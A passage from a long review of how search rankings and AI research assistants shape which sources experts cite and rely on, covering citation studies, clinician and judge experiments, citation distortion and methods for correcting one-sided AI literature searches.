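Evans asked how citation with online access differed from what it would have been without it. Larivière and colleagues asked how citation changed over time, whatever the cause. Suppose that authors in some field cited 50% of its recent papers in 1990. Longer reference lists and more citing authors would have raised the figure to 70% by 2005, but online searching held it at 60%. Evans would correctly report that online access had lowered the figure by ten points, and Larivière and colleagues would correctly report that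 the figure had risen by ten points since 1990.

Evans reports that the number of different articles cited rose every year between 1965 and 2005, and claims only that it would have risen faster had the journals stayed on paper. Larivière and colleagues concede that they did not take online availability into account and so cannot rule out that it concentrates citations. They still conclude that the effect Evans describes is either marginal or an artefact, because most journals were online by then and citations had spread out anyway.

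"Marginal" goes too far, because a larger opposing effect can mask a large one. But the overall trend makes Evans's biggest figures hard to believe. If online access had cut the number of different articles cited by two thirds, something else would have had to triple it just to keep the total level.

The two studies also differ in what they counted. Evans counted citations made in a given year to articles from the previous 20 years, journal by journal, while Larivière and colleagues tracked citations to each year's new papers soon after publication, across whole disciplines. Both findings could hold if authors neglected a journal's old volumes while more of its new articles were cited at least once. But the two studies disagree outright about the age of cited work. In a letter to *Science* in January 2009, which The Scholarly Kitchen quotes, Larivière and colleagues wrote that researchers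 were increasingly relying on older science.

McCabe and Snyder (2015), in *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, re-examined a different claim, that putting an article online greatly increases its citations. Using economics and business journals, they found that the enormous gains in earlier studies disappeared once they controlled for article quality. The one clear exception was JSTOR, an archive of journal back issues, which raised citations by around 10%. Their result concerns how many citations articles get, so it does not refute Evans on how those citations are distributed. It does suggest caution about any large effect inferred from the dates on which journals went online, because publishers did not choose those dates at random.

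The evidence does not support the claim that science as a whole cites a narrower range of work than it did before online search. Online access may have slowed the growth of that range, but the size of this effect is unsettled, and none of these studies isolates the effect of relevance ranking.

### Court decisions

People make two opposing claims about search tools in law. One is that full-text search made lawyers less dependent on West's Key Numbers, the headings that organize its printed digests. A lawyer can now search for the facts of her case, and may bring together decisions that no editor had connected. If this is right, courts should be citing a more varied set of precedents.

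Key Numbers are still in use, however. Thomson Reuters lists them among Westlaw's ranking signals, so they affect the results of lawyers who never open the digest. A researcher could test the claim by counting how many different precedents courts cited, and from how many Key Number topics, before and after courts and law firms adopted full-text search. No study appears to have done this.

In *Predict and Suspect*, Maggen (2021) makes the opposing claim that software can stop the law from developing even when it only assists human decisions. His example is an imagined system that helps teachers and doctors decide whether they must report suspected child abuse. Its designers train it on the current legal definition of abuse. If public attitudes to the physical punishment of children later change, the system still flags only what the old definition covers, so cases that might have led a judge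 to reconsider the definition never reach court.

Maggen offers a thought experiment about a filter, not a search engine, and gives no citation data. The argument still applies to a ranking that learns from past use, because such a ranking favours the precedents that lawyers already rely on. It applies with less force, since a lawyer can read further down a list but a judge cannot hear a case that nobody reported. Litigation also has a safeguard that child protection lacks, because the other side's lawyer gains from finding the neglected decision and may search a different database.

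The closest data on whether search tools narrow what judges cite are indirect. The press release on Evans's study reports that the trend towards citing fewer articles was less noticeable in legal scholarship, but that covers professors' journal articles, not judgments. The Irish Wikipedia trial showed that greater prominence can redirect judges' citations, at least in the High Court. It compared decisions with and without a Wikipedia article, so it cannot show whether judges cited a narrower range of precedents overall.

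Mart's comparisons of legal databases suggest that the feedback loop is weak in some tools. The databases' lists overlap so little that lawyers researching the same question won't all see the same ten cases, as long as they use different databases. Mergers between vendors weaken this protection. In the one search that Mart repeated after three years, most of the cases on the Lexis list were new, while Google Scholar listed the same cases in a different order. A ranking that relies heavily on citation counts should be that stable, but a single search is weak evidence.

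Even good citation data would not show whether legal doctrine had stopped changing, because courts can cite the same old case for a new proposition or cite many new cases that all repeat an old rule.

### What scientists who use AI read and cite

AI tools have reopened the dispute about narrowing. The most direct evidence on people's behaviour, from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), points towards wider citation.

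One study used the logs of arXiv, which record whether a reader arrived from Google or from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, and the researchers compared changes in reading among visitors from Bing and visitors from Google over the same period. After the launch, Bing's visitors opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the median age of the documents they opened fell by 0.18 years. They also opened works with fewer existing citations.

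The team then examined 101.6 million citations from preprints on three archives. They identified authors who had started to use language models by looking for signs of AI writing in their abstracts, and compared their later papers with those of similar authors who showed no such signs. The adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though this effect was not statistically significant in the archive that covers social science and law. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had a 2.34% lower citation impact.

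Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI helps scholars draw on a more diverse body of knowledge, but acknowledge that they cannot establish cause because authors chose whether to use AI. Their method also detects AI writing rather than AI searching, so a physicist who asks a model to polish her abstract counts as an adopter even if she found every source without AI. The Bing comparison avoids this problem, but many visitors from Bing probably never opened the chatbot.

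The difference in citation impact is small, and part of it may be due to age, since newer papers have had less time to collect citations. Evans also found a shift to newer work and treated it as a sign of narrowing, because scholars were neglecting the past. Newer references could mean a wider or a narrower view, depending on how many different works the field cites. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the average age and popularity of the cited works, which does not show whether all the adopters were citing the same ones.

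### What models suggest

Language models asked for references, by contrast, can favour papers that are already heavily cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to suggest replacements. The suggested papers that actually existed had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The gap remained after the team adjusted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

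*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test across many disciplines. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper contained. They could match only about 43% of the 274,951 generated references to real works. About 90% of the matched works were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the rate among the papers' original references. The matched works fitted the papers' subjects about as well as the original references did. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a masked-citation test of six models, also found that models over-cite popular papers.

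In both earlier tests, the models worked from memory, without a search tool. Famous papers appear more often in training text, so a model recalls them more easily. The first test supports this explanation, because when GPT-4 invented a reference, the paper the authors had actually cited tended to have few citations.

The findings on models and on people do not conflict, perhaps because a scientist who asks for suggestions can ignore them or ask a narrower question than "what should this paper cite?" A chatbot connected to a search engine also draws on what the engine finds. People may type longer and more specific questions into a chatbot than into a search box. Such questions return shorter lists, and Fortunato and colleagues found that obscure pages do well when lists are short. None of these studies tested this explanation.

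However, a search tool does not remove a model's own preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from three companies random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, and let them cite at most ten from each set. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The tenth of the papers that each model cited most received between 23% and 30% of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. Since the models could not see which papers were popular, they were responding to the text.

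The models also favoured largely the same papers, whichever company had built them. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration. In Mart's legal databases, by contrast, using several tools gives a lawyer access to a much wider set of cases. Eight human experts who chose from some of the same sets showed no comparable shared preference, although one of them completed 41 of the 53 sets they covered. The experiment used a single topic and random sets, so it measured which papers models prefer among those they are given, but not which papers reach a published reference list.

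### Research that uses AI methods

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026), compared about 311,000 natural science papers that used AI methods with the rest of the 41.3 million papers in its 1980 to 2025 sample. It reported a narrowing that readers could easily attribute to AI search.

Researchers measured how much ground a group of papers covers by using a language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of the group to its most distant paper. By this measure, research that used AI covered 4.63% less ground than research that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another. Citations to AI papers were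 more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 against 0.690 for other papers.

The AI in Hao and colleagues' study is mostly a laboratory method. The most common techniques include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that analyse images. A biologist who uses one to identify cells may still have found her sources in PubMed. The researchers found that the narrowing had much to do with the availability of data, since AI methods work best where there is plenty to train them on. Scientists would crowd into data-rich subjects even if they all had perfect search tools.

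## From what experts cite to what they conclude

A reference list shows which documents an expert cited, but not which of them influenced the expert's conclusion. If a search tool changes only the citations, patients still get the same treatment and clients the same advice. Whether it also changes conclusions depends on how experts use what they find.

### Reliance and support

An expert relies on a source when it changes her judgement, and cites it for support when she has already reached the judgement and wants to show that it is well founded. The footnote looks the same in both cases. She relied on the source if her conclusion would have been different had she not found it.

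If the physician meant to prescribe the drug but decided against it after finding the systematic review, she relied on the review. If she found only the older trial and cited it in the patient's notes, the trial merely supported her decision, because she would have prescribed the drug anyway. Jon Bing's test of relevance, which van Opijnen and Santos borrowed, is similar but concerns the expert's argument, which a source can change without changing her conclusion.

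The test is harder to apply when sources are interchangeable, such as ten decisions that state the same rule. A lawyer who read one of them relied on the rule but not on that particular decision, so it is better to ask what she would have advised without any of the ten. A source can also make an expert more confident in a conclusion without changing it, and that confidence may stop her from reconsidering it later.

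Experts can't reliably apply the test to themselves, because they can't go back and decide the case without the source. Researchers can approximate the test by asking an expert a question, letting the expert search, and asking again. Some people change their answers without reading anything, so a good experiment also includes questions that people answer twice with no search in between.

### Clinicians before and after a search

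In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) gave 75 Australian doctors and senior nurses eight clinical scenarios. In one scenario, they had to decide whether evidence supports inserting ear tubes in a child with normal hearing (it does not). The clinicians had an average of 17 years of experience, according to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, which describes the same experiment. They answered from memory, then searched a system that included PubMed, clinical guidelines and selected journals, and answered again.

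The share of correct answers rose from 29% before the search to 50% after it. Clinicians corrected a wrong answer in 33% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7%. In 21% they were already right and found evidence that agreed with them, and in 40% they were wrong both before and after. These shares are approximate, since 33% and 21% add up to 54% correct after the search, not 50%. By the test above, the 21% are cases of support, and the 33% and 7% may be cases of reliance.

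The differences between the professions also suggest reliance on search results. Before searching, family doctors answered 41% of the questions correctly, hospital doctors 35% and nurse consultants 17%. Afterwards the groups no longer differed significantly, so the nurses' answers must have depended a good deal on what they found.

A smaller study gave a much less encouraging result. McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) let 23 primary care physicians in Canada and the United States look up two questions each in whatever electronic resources they liked. The physicians got 18 of the 46 answers right before searching and 19 afterwards. Preddie (2008), in *Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources do not Guarantee Accuracy*, reports that six wrong answers became right and five right answers became wrong. McKibbon and Fridsma suggested possible causes for the new errors, but did not test which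 was responsible: poor choice of resources, ineffective searches, lack of time and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what a computer offers over other evidence.

*Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* (McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues, 2013) included the control that the earlier studies lacked. The researchers asked 110 primary care physicians 14 yes-or-no questions about treatment, such as whether patients with asthma should double their inhaled steroids at the start of a flare-up (no). Each physician then searched PubMed on four of the questions, normally two they had answered correctly and two they had not, without knowing which were which. The physicians then answered all 14 questions again, including the ten they had not searched.

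| Study | Answers | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook and colleagues | 600 | 29% | 50% | 33% | 7% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | 46 | 39% | 41% | 13% | 11% |
| McKibbon and colleagues, searched questions | 440 | 50% (by design) | 60% | 19% | 9% |

The last two columns give shares of all answers, so they understate the risk that a search will turn a right answer wrong. Of the 222 answers that were right before a PubMed search, 41 (18%) were wrong afterwards, compared with about 6% of the right answers to questions that nobody searched. Physicians also corrected 39% of their wrong answers after searching, but fewer than 10% without a search. These differences show that physicians relied on what they found, even though it sometimes misled them.

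The counts don't show whether the ranking was to blame. PubMed had no relevance sort when the physicians took part, in the winter of 2011 to 2012. The researchers did vary which articles could appear, by sending half of the searches through PubMed's Clinical Queries, a filter meant to keep only studies with sound methods. The filter made no significant difference to the physicians' final answers, which were 59.1% correct with it and 61.4% correct without it. They also picked out methodologically sound articles about as often either way. However, the experiment reached fewer than half of its planned searches, and its participants were volunteers who regularly rated medical research, so they may have needed a filter less than most.

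### Prior belief and the order of reading

Lau and Coiera (2007), in *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?*, reanalyzed the records of Westbrook's 75 clinicians to see what had influenced their final answers. They used 400 search sessions from the six scenarios with a clear correct answer. Clinicians who were right before searching were right afterwards in 78% of sessions, compared with 55% for those who were wrong at first (p < 0.001).

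Lau and Coiera call this anchoring, the pull of an earlier belief on how a person reads new evidence. The documents the clinicians opened should have narrowed the gap, because those who started out wrong mostly opened documents associated with the right answer, and vice versa. But anchoring isn't necessarily a bias. A clinician who knows the answer probably also knows more about the subject and is better at spotting a misleading paper, so she has good reason to give her training some weight against one abstract she has just read.

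Lau and Coiera tested whether the order in which people read documents mattered. To estimate which answer each document favoured, they divided the share of people with the right answer who had opened it by the share of people with the wrong answer who had. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second had opened it, the ratio was 3. A document with a ratio above 1 counted as favouring the right answer, and one with a ratio below 1 as favouring the wrong answer. They then checked how often people's final answers agreed with the documents they had opened first, last and in between. They ran the same analysis on a new experiment in which students answered consumer health questions, such as whether vitamin C prevents colds.

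| When the person opened the document | Clinicians' answers that agreed with it | Students' answers that agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75.3% | 92.4% |
| In the middle | 72.8% | 89.5% |
| Last | 73.5% | 83.8% |

The students' answers agreed most with what they had read first (p = 0.026). Reading order made no detectable difference among the clinicians (p = 0.76). Lau and Coiera offer several explanations, including that the clinicians' sample was too small to reveal a weak effect. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the analysis covered 944 documents opened by clinicians and only 712 opened by students. Another possibility is that training protects clinicians from this effect, but Lau and Coiera doubt it, since other studies have found that doctors reach different diagnoses when they receive the same information in a different order.

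Reading order is also only loosely related to rank. The clinicians ran more than four searches per question and opened between four and five documents, so the first document they read may have been at the top of a list only briefly, if at all. A high rank could still make people more likely to open a document, but this analysis covers only documents that they opened.

### A better ranking and the same answers

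van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman (2020), in *Do better search engines really equate to better clinical decisions?*, tested much more of the chain from ranking to conclusion. They recruited 16 doctors, 8 nurses and 85 final-year medical students in Australia, who answered 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a search tool covering 733,138 open-access articles. Without telling the participants, the tool alternated between two rankings from question to question. One was BM25. The other was an improved version of the system that had done best in a research competition on similar questions. On the competition's own queries, the newer system's first ten results had a precision of 48%, against 36% for BM25.

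Searching again raised the share of correct answers from 34% to 54%. The choice of ranking made almost no difference, with 54% correct using the newer system and 53% using BM25. If each answer is treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of about six, so a modest benefit is still possible. When real people typed the queries, several to a question, the newer system's lead on a version of NDCG also shrank to 9%. The participants may have made up for a weaker list by searching again.

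One comparison did favour the better ranking. When participants had only three minutes, they abandoned a right answer in 16% of cases with BM25 and 10% with the newer system (p = 0.036). There was no such difference with six or nine minutes. This is one significant result among many comparisons, so it could be a fluke, but it makes sense that ranking matters most to people who have no time to read past the first few results. Participants also did somewhat better with the newer system on the eight hardest questions, with 38% correct against 31%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

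Van der Vegt and colleagues tried to identify the documents that changed people's minds by asking participants to rate every document they opened. They called a document a "turning point" if someone rated it essential before moving from a wrong answer to the right one, and "derailing" if someone rated it essential before answering wrongly. This is a workable approximation to the test for reliance, but it depends on participants' own ratings, and a derailing document may only have supported a mistake the person had already made. Some documents were both, so participants rated the same article essential and then gave opposite answers.

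Using these categories, van der Vegt and colleagues concluded that interpreting documents correctly contributed much more to success than the quality of the ranking. Missing documents were not the main problem, because a physician had checked that the collection held at least one relevant document for every question. The result is limited evidence about search tools in general, because both rankings matched text reasonably well and neither was designed to favour popular or sponsored articles. Most participants were students, and experienced physicians might read the documents better.

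### When the tool gives the answer

Newer trials have given clinicians an answer or a suggestion instead of the list that older trials gave them. *Impact of a mobile reference application on the efficiency and accuracy* compared three ways for 37 hospital staff in Italy and France to look up facts about pacemakers and similar implants. Staff got 56.8% of answers right with conventional methods, 80.4% with AI-assisted search and 95.9% with a specialised reference app. The app gave the correct answer to all 148 questions, but staff still wrote down six wrong answers. Most of the wrong answers from the AI search were worded as confidently as the right ones.

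These were factual questions with no strong prior belief to overcome. In diagnosis, clinicians sometimes rely on suggestions too much and sometimes too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists did without one, but gaps this large suggest the wrong suggestions changed many of their ratings. The suggestions were probably wrong more often than any hospital would tolerate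 in a real product.

A randomised trial of 50 physicians points to the opposite problem, too little use of the tool's answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians who had a language model as well as their usual resources scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those with the usual resources alone, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it must often have ignored its better answers or failed to draw them out. That model dates from 2024 or earlier, and a later trial mentioned in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found a modest benefit.

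### Judges and precedent

Experiments with real judges suggest that the reasons judges publish can be a misleading record of what they relied on, even though law might seem to keep a better record than medicine does. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each with the file of a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly altered. They independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

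Surveyed law professors expected the precedent to matter more. It had no detectable effect on the decisions, while the rate at which judges upheld the decision under appeal differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Someone who read only these reasons would have thought the judges relied on the precedent. The precedent was support, by the test of whether the outcome would have been different without it.

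*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a much larger version, with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. The judges decided an international criminal appeal and set the prison sentence, while the computer logged which documents they used. Each judge received a precedent that went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him. The researchers found no effect of precedent and no differences between common-law countries, where courts treat earlier decisions as a source of law, and civil-law countries, where codes come first.

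Lawyers can object that the cases were artificial. The researchers used realistic files and allowed nearly an hour, which is more than many laboratory studies do, but nobody went to prison, no advocate argued in person, and no higher court could overturn the result. In real life, the threat of reversal gives judges a strong reason to follow precedent.

The 2016 study's small sample is a serious problem. With about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, and with judges upholding around half of the decisions, the two rates have to differ by about 35 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. A precedent that changed the vote of one judge in five would usually have gone undetected. The defendant's effect was large enough to detect, but small studies that find large effects often overestimate them. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61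 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected the outcome and at best weak evidence that the law did. The experiment with 299 judges best addresses the concern about sample size.

The kind of precedent matters even more. The 2016 precedent was weak by design, and those in the seven-country study were horizontal, meaning they came from a court at the same level. Courts are often free to depart from such decisions. Neither experiment tested a binding decision from a higher court, such as the 1950s appellate ruling that governs the radiation case. The experiments also could not include disputes that never reach a judge. When binding authority clearly answers a question, lawyers tend to advise clients to settle or not to sue, so precedent may have most of its effect before any judge is involved.

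Other evidence suggests that legal training may have some effect. Kahan, Evans and colleagues found that it gave people some resistance to politically biased reasoning, but only in decisions that involved legal reasoning. However, *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) reports the same experiment with 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The students followed the law rather than their sympathies, while the judges did the reverse. Perhaps students treat a case as an exam question and judges treat it as a dispute between people, but the experiment did not test this.

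Ranking played no part in these experiments, because the researchers gave each judge the file. They were a favourable test of whether a precedent can change an outcome, since no judge had to find it first. If a weak precedent in the file doesn't change a decision, its position on a Westlaw list won't either. The Irish Wikipedia trial fits this view, since most of the extra High Court citations were neutral descriptions of the law.

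A citation that only supports a decision can still have consequences in law that it would not have in a patient's notes, because later courts read the written reasons and may follow them. If a judge decides for one reason but cites a prominent case in support of another, the cited case gains authority, and a future judge may feel bound by it and rely on it. None of these experiments could measure that effect, which might take decades to appear.

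### How citation turned a claim into a fact

In science, too, support for a claim can lead researchers to rely on it. Greenberg's *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009) examined the claim that muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, produces beta amyloid and is damaged by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg traced the 675 citations between 242 papers that addressed the claim. Many of these papers presented it as established, although the evidence for it was weak and disputed.

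*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes his explanation, which has several parts:

- Citation bias, in which authors cite the papers that favour the claim and neglect those that weaken or refute it.
- Amplification, in which papers with no data on the claim repeat it.
- Invention, for example when one paper proposes a hypothesis and later papers cite it as if it had shown the hypothesis to be true.

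Suppose two papers report data for a claim and two report data against it. A review cites only the first two, and 20 later papers cite the review. Someone who searches the subject finds 23 papers that endorse the claim and two that dispute it, although the evidence is evenly split.

The test for reliance has to cover everything that derives from the same two experiments, much as it had to cover all ten decisions that state the same rule. It gives a strange result when applied to a single citation. Any one of the twenty authors could have cited a different paper for the same point, so each citation looks like mere support, even though the next reader relies on the citations together.

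The lung surgery paper reports the same pattern in research on operations to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. It mapped citations among 51 follow-up studies and the colorectal cancer studies they cited, 72 in all. A paper by Åberg and colleagues that questioned whether the operation works was cited only twice. The lung surgery paper describes "mutual citation amongst authors with shared beliefs", though its own tone is not neutral. If its account is right, shared belief in the operation affected which patients had surgery.

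Citations can also fail to lead to a source for a claim. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced well-known figures about irrigation, food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, and counted the citation chains that ended in a document that gave no source for the figure or did not contain it.

Raw citation counts don't reveal selective citation and can add to it. In *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a network analysis of research on pools and childhood asthma, the most cited article was the 2003 one that started the subject, with 26 citations, or 76% of those it could have received. A 2011 article had 11 citations out of a possible 12. A tool that ranked by citation count would put the 2003 article far ahead, although the 2011 article was cited at a higher rate. Five of the six most cited researchers worked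 in the same group.

PubMed's relevance ranking can't explain why the researchers Greenberg studied left out contrary papers, because he published four years before PubMed had a relevance sort. Gaps in PubMed's coverage can't explain it either, because he built his network from papers that PubMed indexed. The researchers could have found the contrary papers, but they either chose not to cite them or did not look. A ranking that favours highly cited papers could then steer people who had no such preference towards the same papers, though Greenberg did not study this. *Micropublications* proposes that papers cite specific claims in machine-readable form, so that software could trace each claim back to the data. This would expose invented facts, but it would not make researchers cite studies that contradict their claims.

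### The hexamethonium death

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for an experiment at the Johns Hopkins Asthma and Allergy Center. She inhaled hexamethonium, a drug that interferes with the nerves of the lungs, so that the researchers could mimic a mild asthma attack. Doctors had used the drug to treat high blood pressure in the 1950s, and the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval in 1972. It had never been approved for inhalation. Roche became very ill within 24 hours and died within a month.

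According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, investigators found that the literature search had relied on PubMed and one current textbook of lung medicine, neither of which showed any cause for concern. Other databases and older textbooks contained warnings of serious lung complications.

The order of results had little to do with the missed warning. PubMed listed the newest articles first at the time, but its records began in the 1960s, so much of the work on hexamethonium was not in the index. This gap in coverage was a cause, and PubMed's users could have known about it. The researcher was at fault for treating one database and one recent book as the whole literature on a drug that was most widely used half a century earlier. A search that finds no warning is weak evidence of safety unless the searcher knows that the collection would include one if it existed.

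It is less certain that finding the warnings would have changed the researcher's mind. At least one earlier volunteer in the experiment had developed mild but persistent breathing symptoms, which he dismissed as a cold. He might have dismissed a warning in an old textbook too. But a thorough search would also have put the warnings before the committee that reviewed the experiment, whose members had less reason to dismiss them.

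PubMed has since added records from the 1940s and 1950s, many of them without abstracts. Someone planning the same experiment today could find the old papers containing the warnings, but they could be far below the first page of results. Best Match gives recent articles extra weight, and a record with only a title has fewer words to match.

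## How AI research assistants select their sources

A physician who searches PubMed decides which results to open and when to stop. When she asks an AI research assistant the same question, software makes those decisions, so how the ranked list affects her conclusion depends on how the assistant uses it.

### From question to cited answer

Products differ in detail, but most assistants follow roughly the same steps:

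1. A language model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A retriever returns a ranked list for each query. It may match words, as BM25 does, or compare meanings by placing the query among the abstracts in the kind of space that Hao and colleagues used to map papers.
3. A second model may re-rank the best results. It reads the query and a document together, which is usually more accurate but too slow for a whole database. PubMed's Best Match divides the work in a similar way.
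4. The assistant opens some of the results, or reads only their titles and snippets.
5. It writes a new query, opens more results or stops. Any new query depends on what it has already read.
6. It writes an answer from what it has read and attaches citations.

AI research assistants discard documents at almost every step. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes a system that writes survey articles. The system first retrieves the 200 papers whose abstracts most resemble the topic, 150 from the database Semantic Scholar and 50 from arXiv or PubMed. It then adds papers that are often cited alongside those it has found. For each section of the survey, it searches again, using the section's title as the query, and finally keeps 50 papers. It removes any paper without a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles, however relevant.

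### A one-sided answer with accurate citations

Suppose the physician asks an assistant whether the drug prevents relapse, and ten papers address the question. Four, including the older trial, favour the drug, and the other six, including the systematic review, count against it.

An AI research assistant searches for a drug's name and "prevents relapse". A trial paper ranks first because its title contains those words. The paper reports that patients who responded early did best, so the assistant next searches for early responders and finds two favourable articles by the same team. Because the three papers agree, the assistant stops searching and writes that three studies support the drug.

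All three citations lead to real papers that report what the answer attributes to them, so the physician could check each one and find nothing wrong. She would have to run her own search to learn that most of the evidence contradicts the answer. If she had searched PubMed instead, she might at least have noticed the review's title further down the page.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested how the order of evidence affects AI agents, which are systems that act in several steps. The tests used invented worlds with fixed sets of documents, and the agents wrote their own queries and chose which results to open. Their final answers depended more on the order of the early evidence when they had to search for documents than when the researchers supplied everything in full at the start. Searching therefore seems to make an agent more sensitive to what it reads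 first.

### Estimating what the unread documents would show

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting a one-sided search and separates three ways it can arise: exposure (which documents the ranked list shows the assistant), selection (which of those it opens), and stopping (when it ends the search, and so misses any later evidence). Readers cannot tell from the finished report which of the three caused a slant.

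The method gives each document a score Y, from −1 if it is clearly against a claim to +1 if it is clearly for it. The target is the average score over the candidate pool, meaning all N documents available for the question:

target = (Y1 + Y2 + ... + YN) / N

In the drug example, the target is (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2. The three papers that the assistant opened average +1.

The correction resembles one that pollsters use. If young people are half as likely as others to answer a survey, a pollster can count each young respondent twice. Xiao and colleagues record the probability p that the assistant would pick the document it did, and the probability s that the search would last until that round. A separate model also predicts a score m for every document in the pool before the search begins. The estimate is

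estimate = M + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

where M is the average prediction over the whole pool, K is the maximum number of rounds, and the sum runs over the rounds that took place. Each term measures how wrong the prediction was for an opened document, and it counts for more if the assistant was unlikely to open that document.

Suppose the ranking gives each of the four favourable papers a 20% chance of being picked in any round, and each of the six unfavourable papers a 3.3% chance. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model predicts 0 for every paper and the search always runs to full length, so M is 0 and s is 1. A favourable paper then contributes 1 / (10 × 0.2) = +0.5, and an unfavourable one contributes −1 / (10 × 0.033) = −3. Four in five picks are favourable, so the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, which is the target. The plain average of the opened papers would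 be +0.6.

A single round, however, gives either +0.5 or −3, and neither is close to −0.2. Xiao and colleagues therefore move the estimate part of the way back towards M, a step called shrinkage, and limit it to between −1 and +1. In their main medical test, they kept a little over half of the correction. If the assistant could never have reached some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single figure. With a tenth of the pool out of reach, the range is 0.2 wide.

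### How far the order of results moved the evidence

Xiao and colleagues kept each pool of documents the same and changed only the order, listing either the supporting or the opposing documents first. One test used 200 medical questions drawn from systematic reviews, with 3,169 studies in total. Other tests used 36 contested claims, each with documents for and against. In one of those tests, Open Deep Research, a publicly available assistant, did the searching.

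The table shows how much the average score differed between the two orders and how far that average was from the target. Scores run from −1 to +1.

| Test | Rounds | Gap between orders, opened documents | Gap, corrected | Error, opened documents | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 4 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Contested claims, public assistant | 2 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
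| Contested claims, longer searches | up to 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

On the medical questions, reordering the same studies shifted the evidence by about an eighth of the scale. The shift was much larger on the contested claims, partly because a document there scores a full +1 or −1 if it supports only one side. In the public assistant's first two rounds, the verdict (for, against or neutral) based on the opened documents differed from the verdict based on the whole pool in 49% of runs. The correction reduced this to 31%. Longer searches did not remove the effect of order, although the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it averages repeated runs first.

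The public assistant's searches also diverged. Each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 64% of pairs and the sequences of documents opened differed in 75%.

To find out which decisions mattered, Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 more searches on medical questions. They replaced the assistant's choice of documents with a random choice, its decision to stop with a fixed ten rounds, both, or neither. They measured the effect of selection by comparing searches that differed only in how the documents were chosen. This effect was fairly repeatable, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68 across three runs of the same question, where 1 would mean an identical effect every time. The correlation for the effect of stopping was only about 0.10, even though the assistants stopped after about five rounds on average. Choosing documents therefore seems to tilt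 the evidence in a consistent direction for a given question, while early stopping mostly adds noise.

The correction can't reveal these effects because it is designed to bring every search back to the same target, so two corrected searches should agree even if they proceeded differently. Xiao and colleagues prove this formally and conclude that measuring the influence of search decisions requires changing those decisions.

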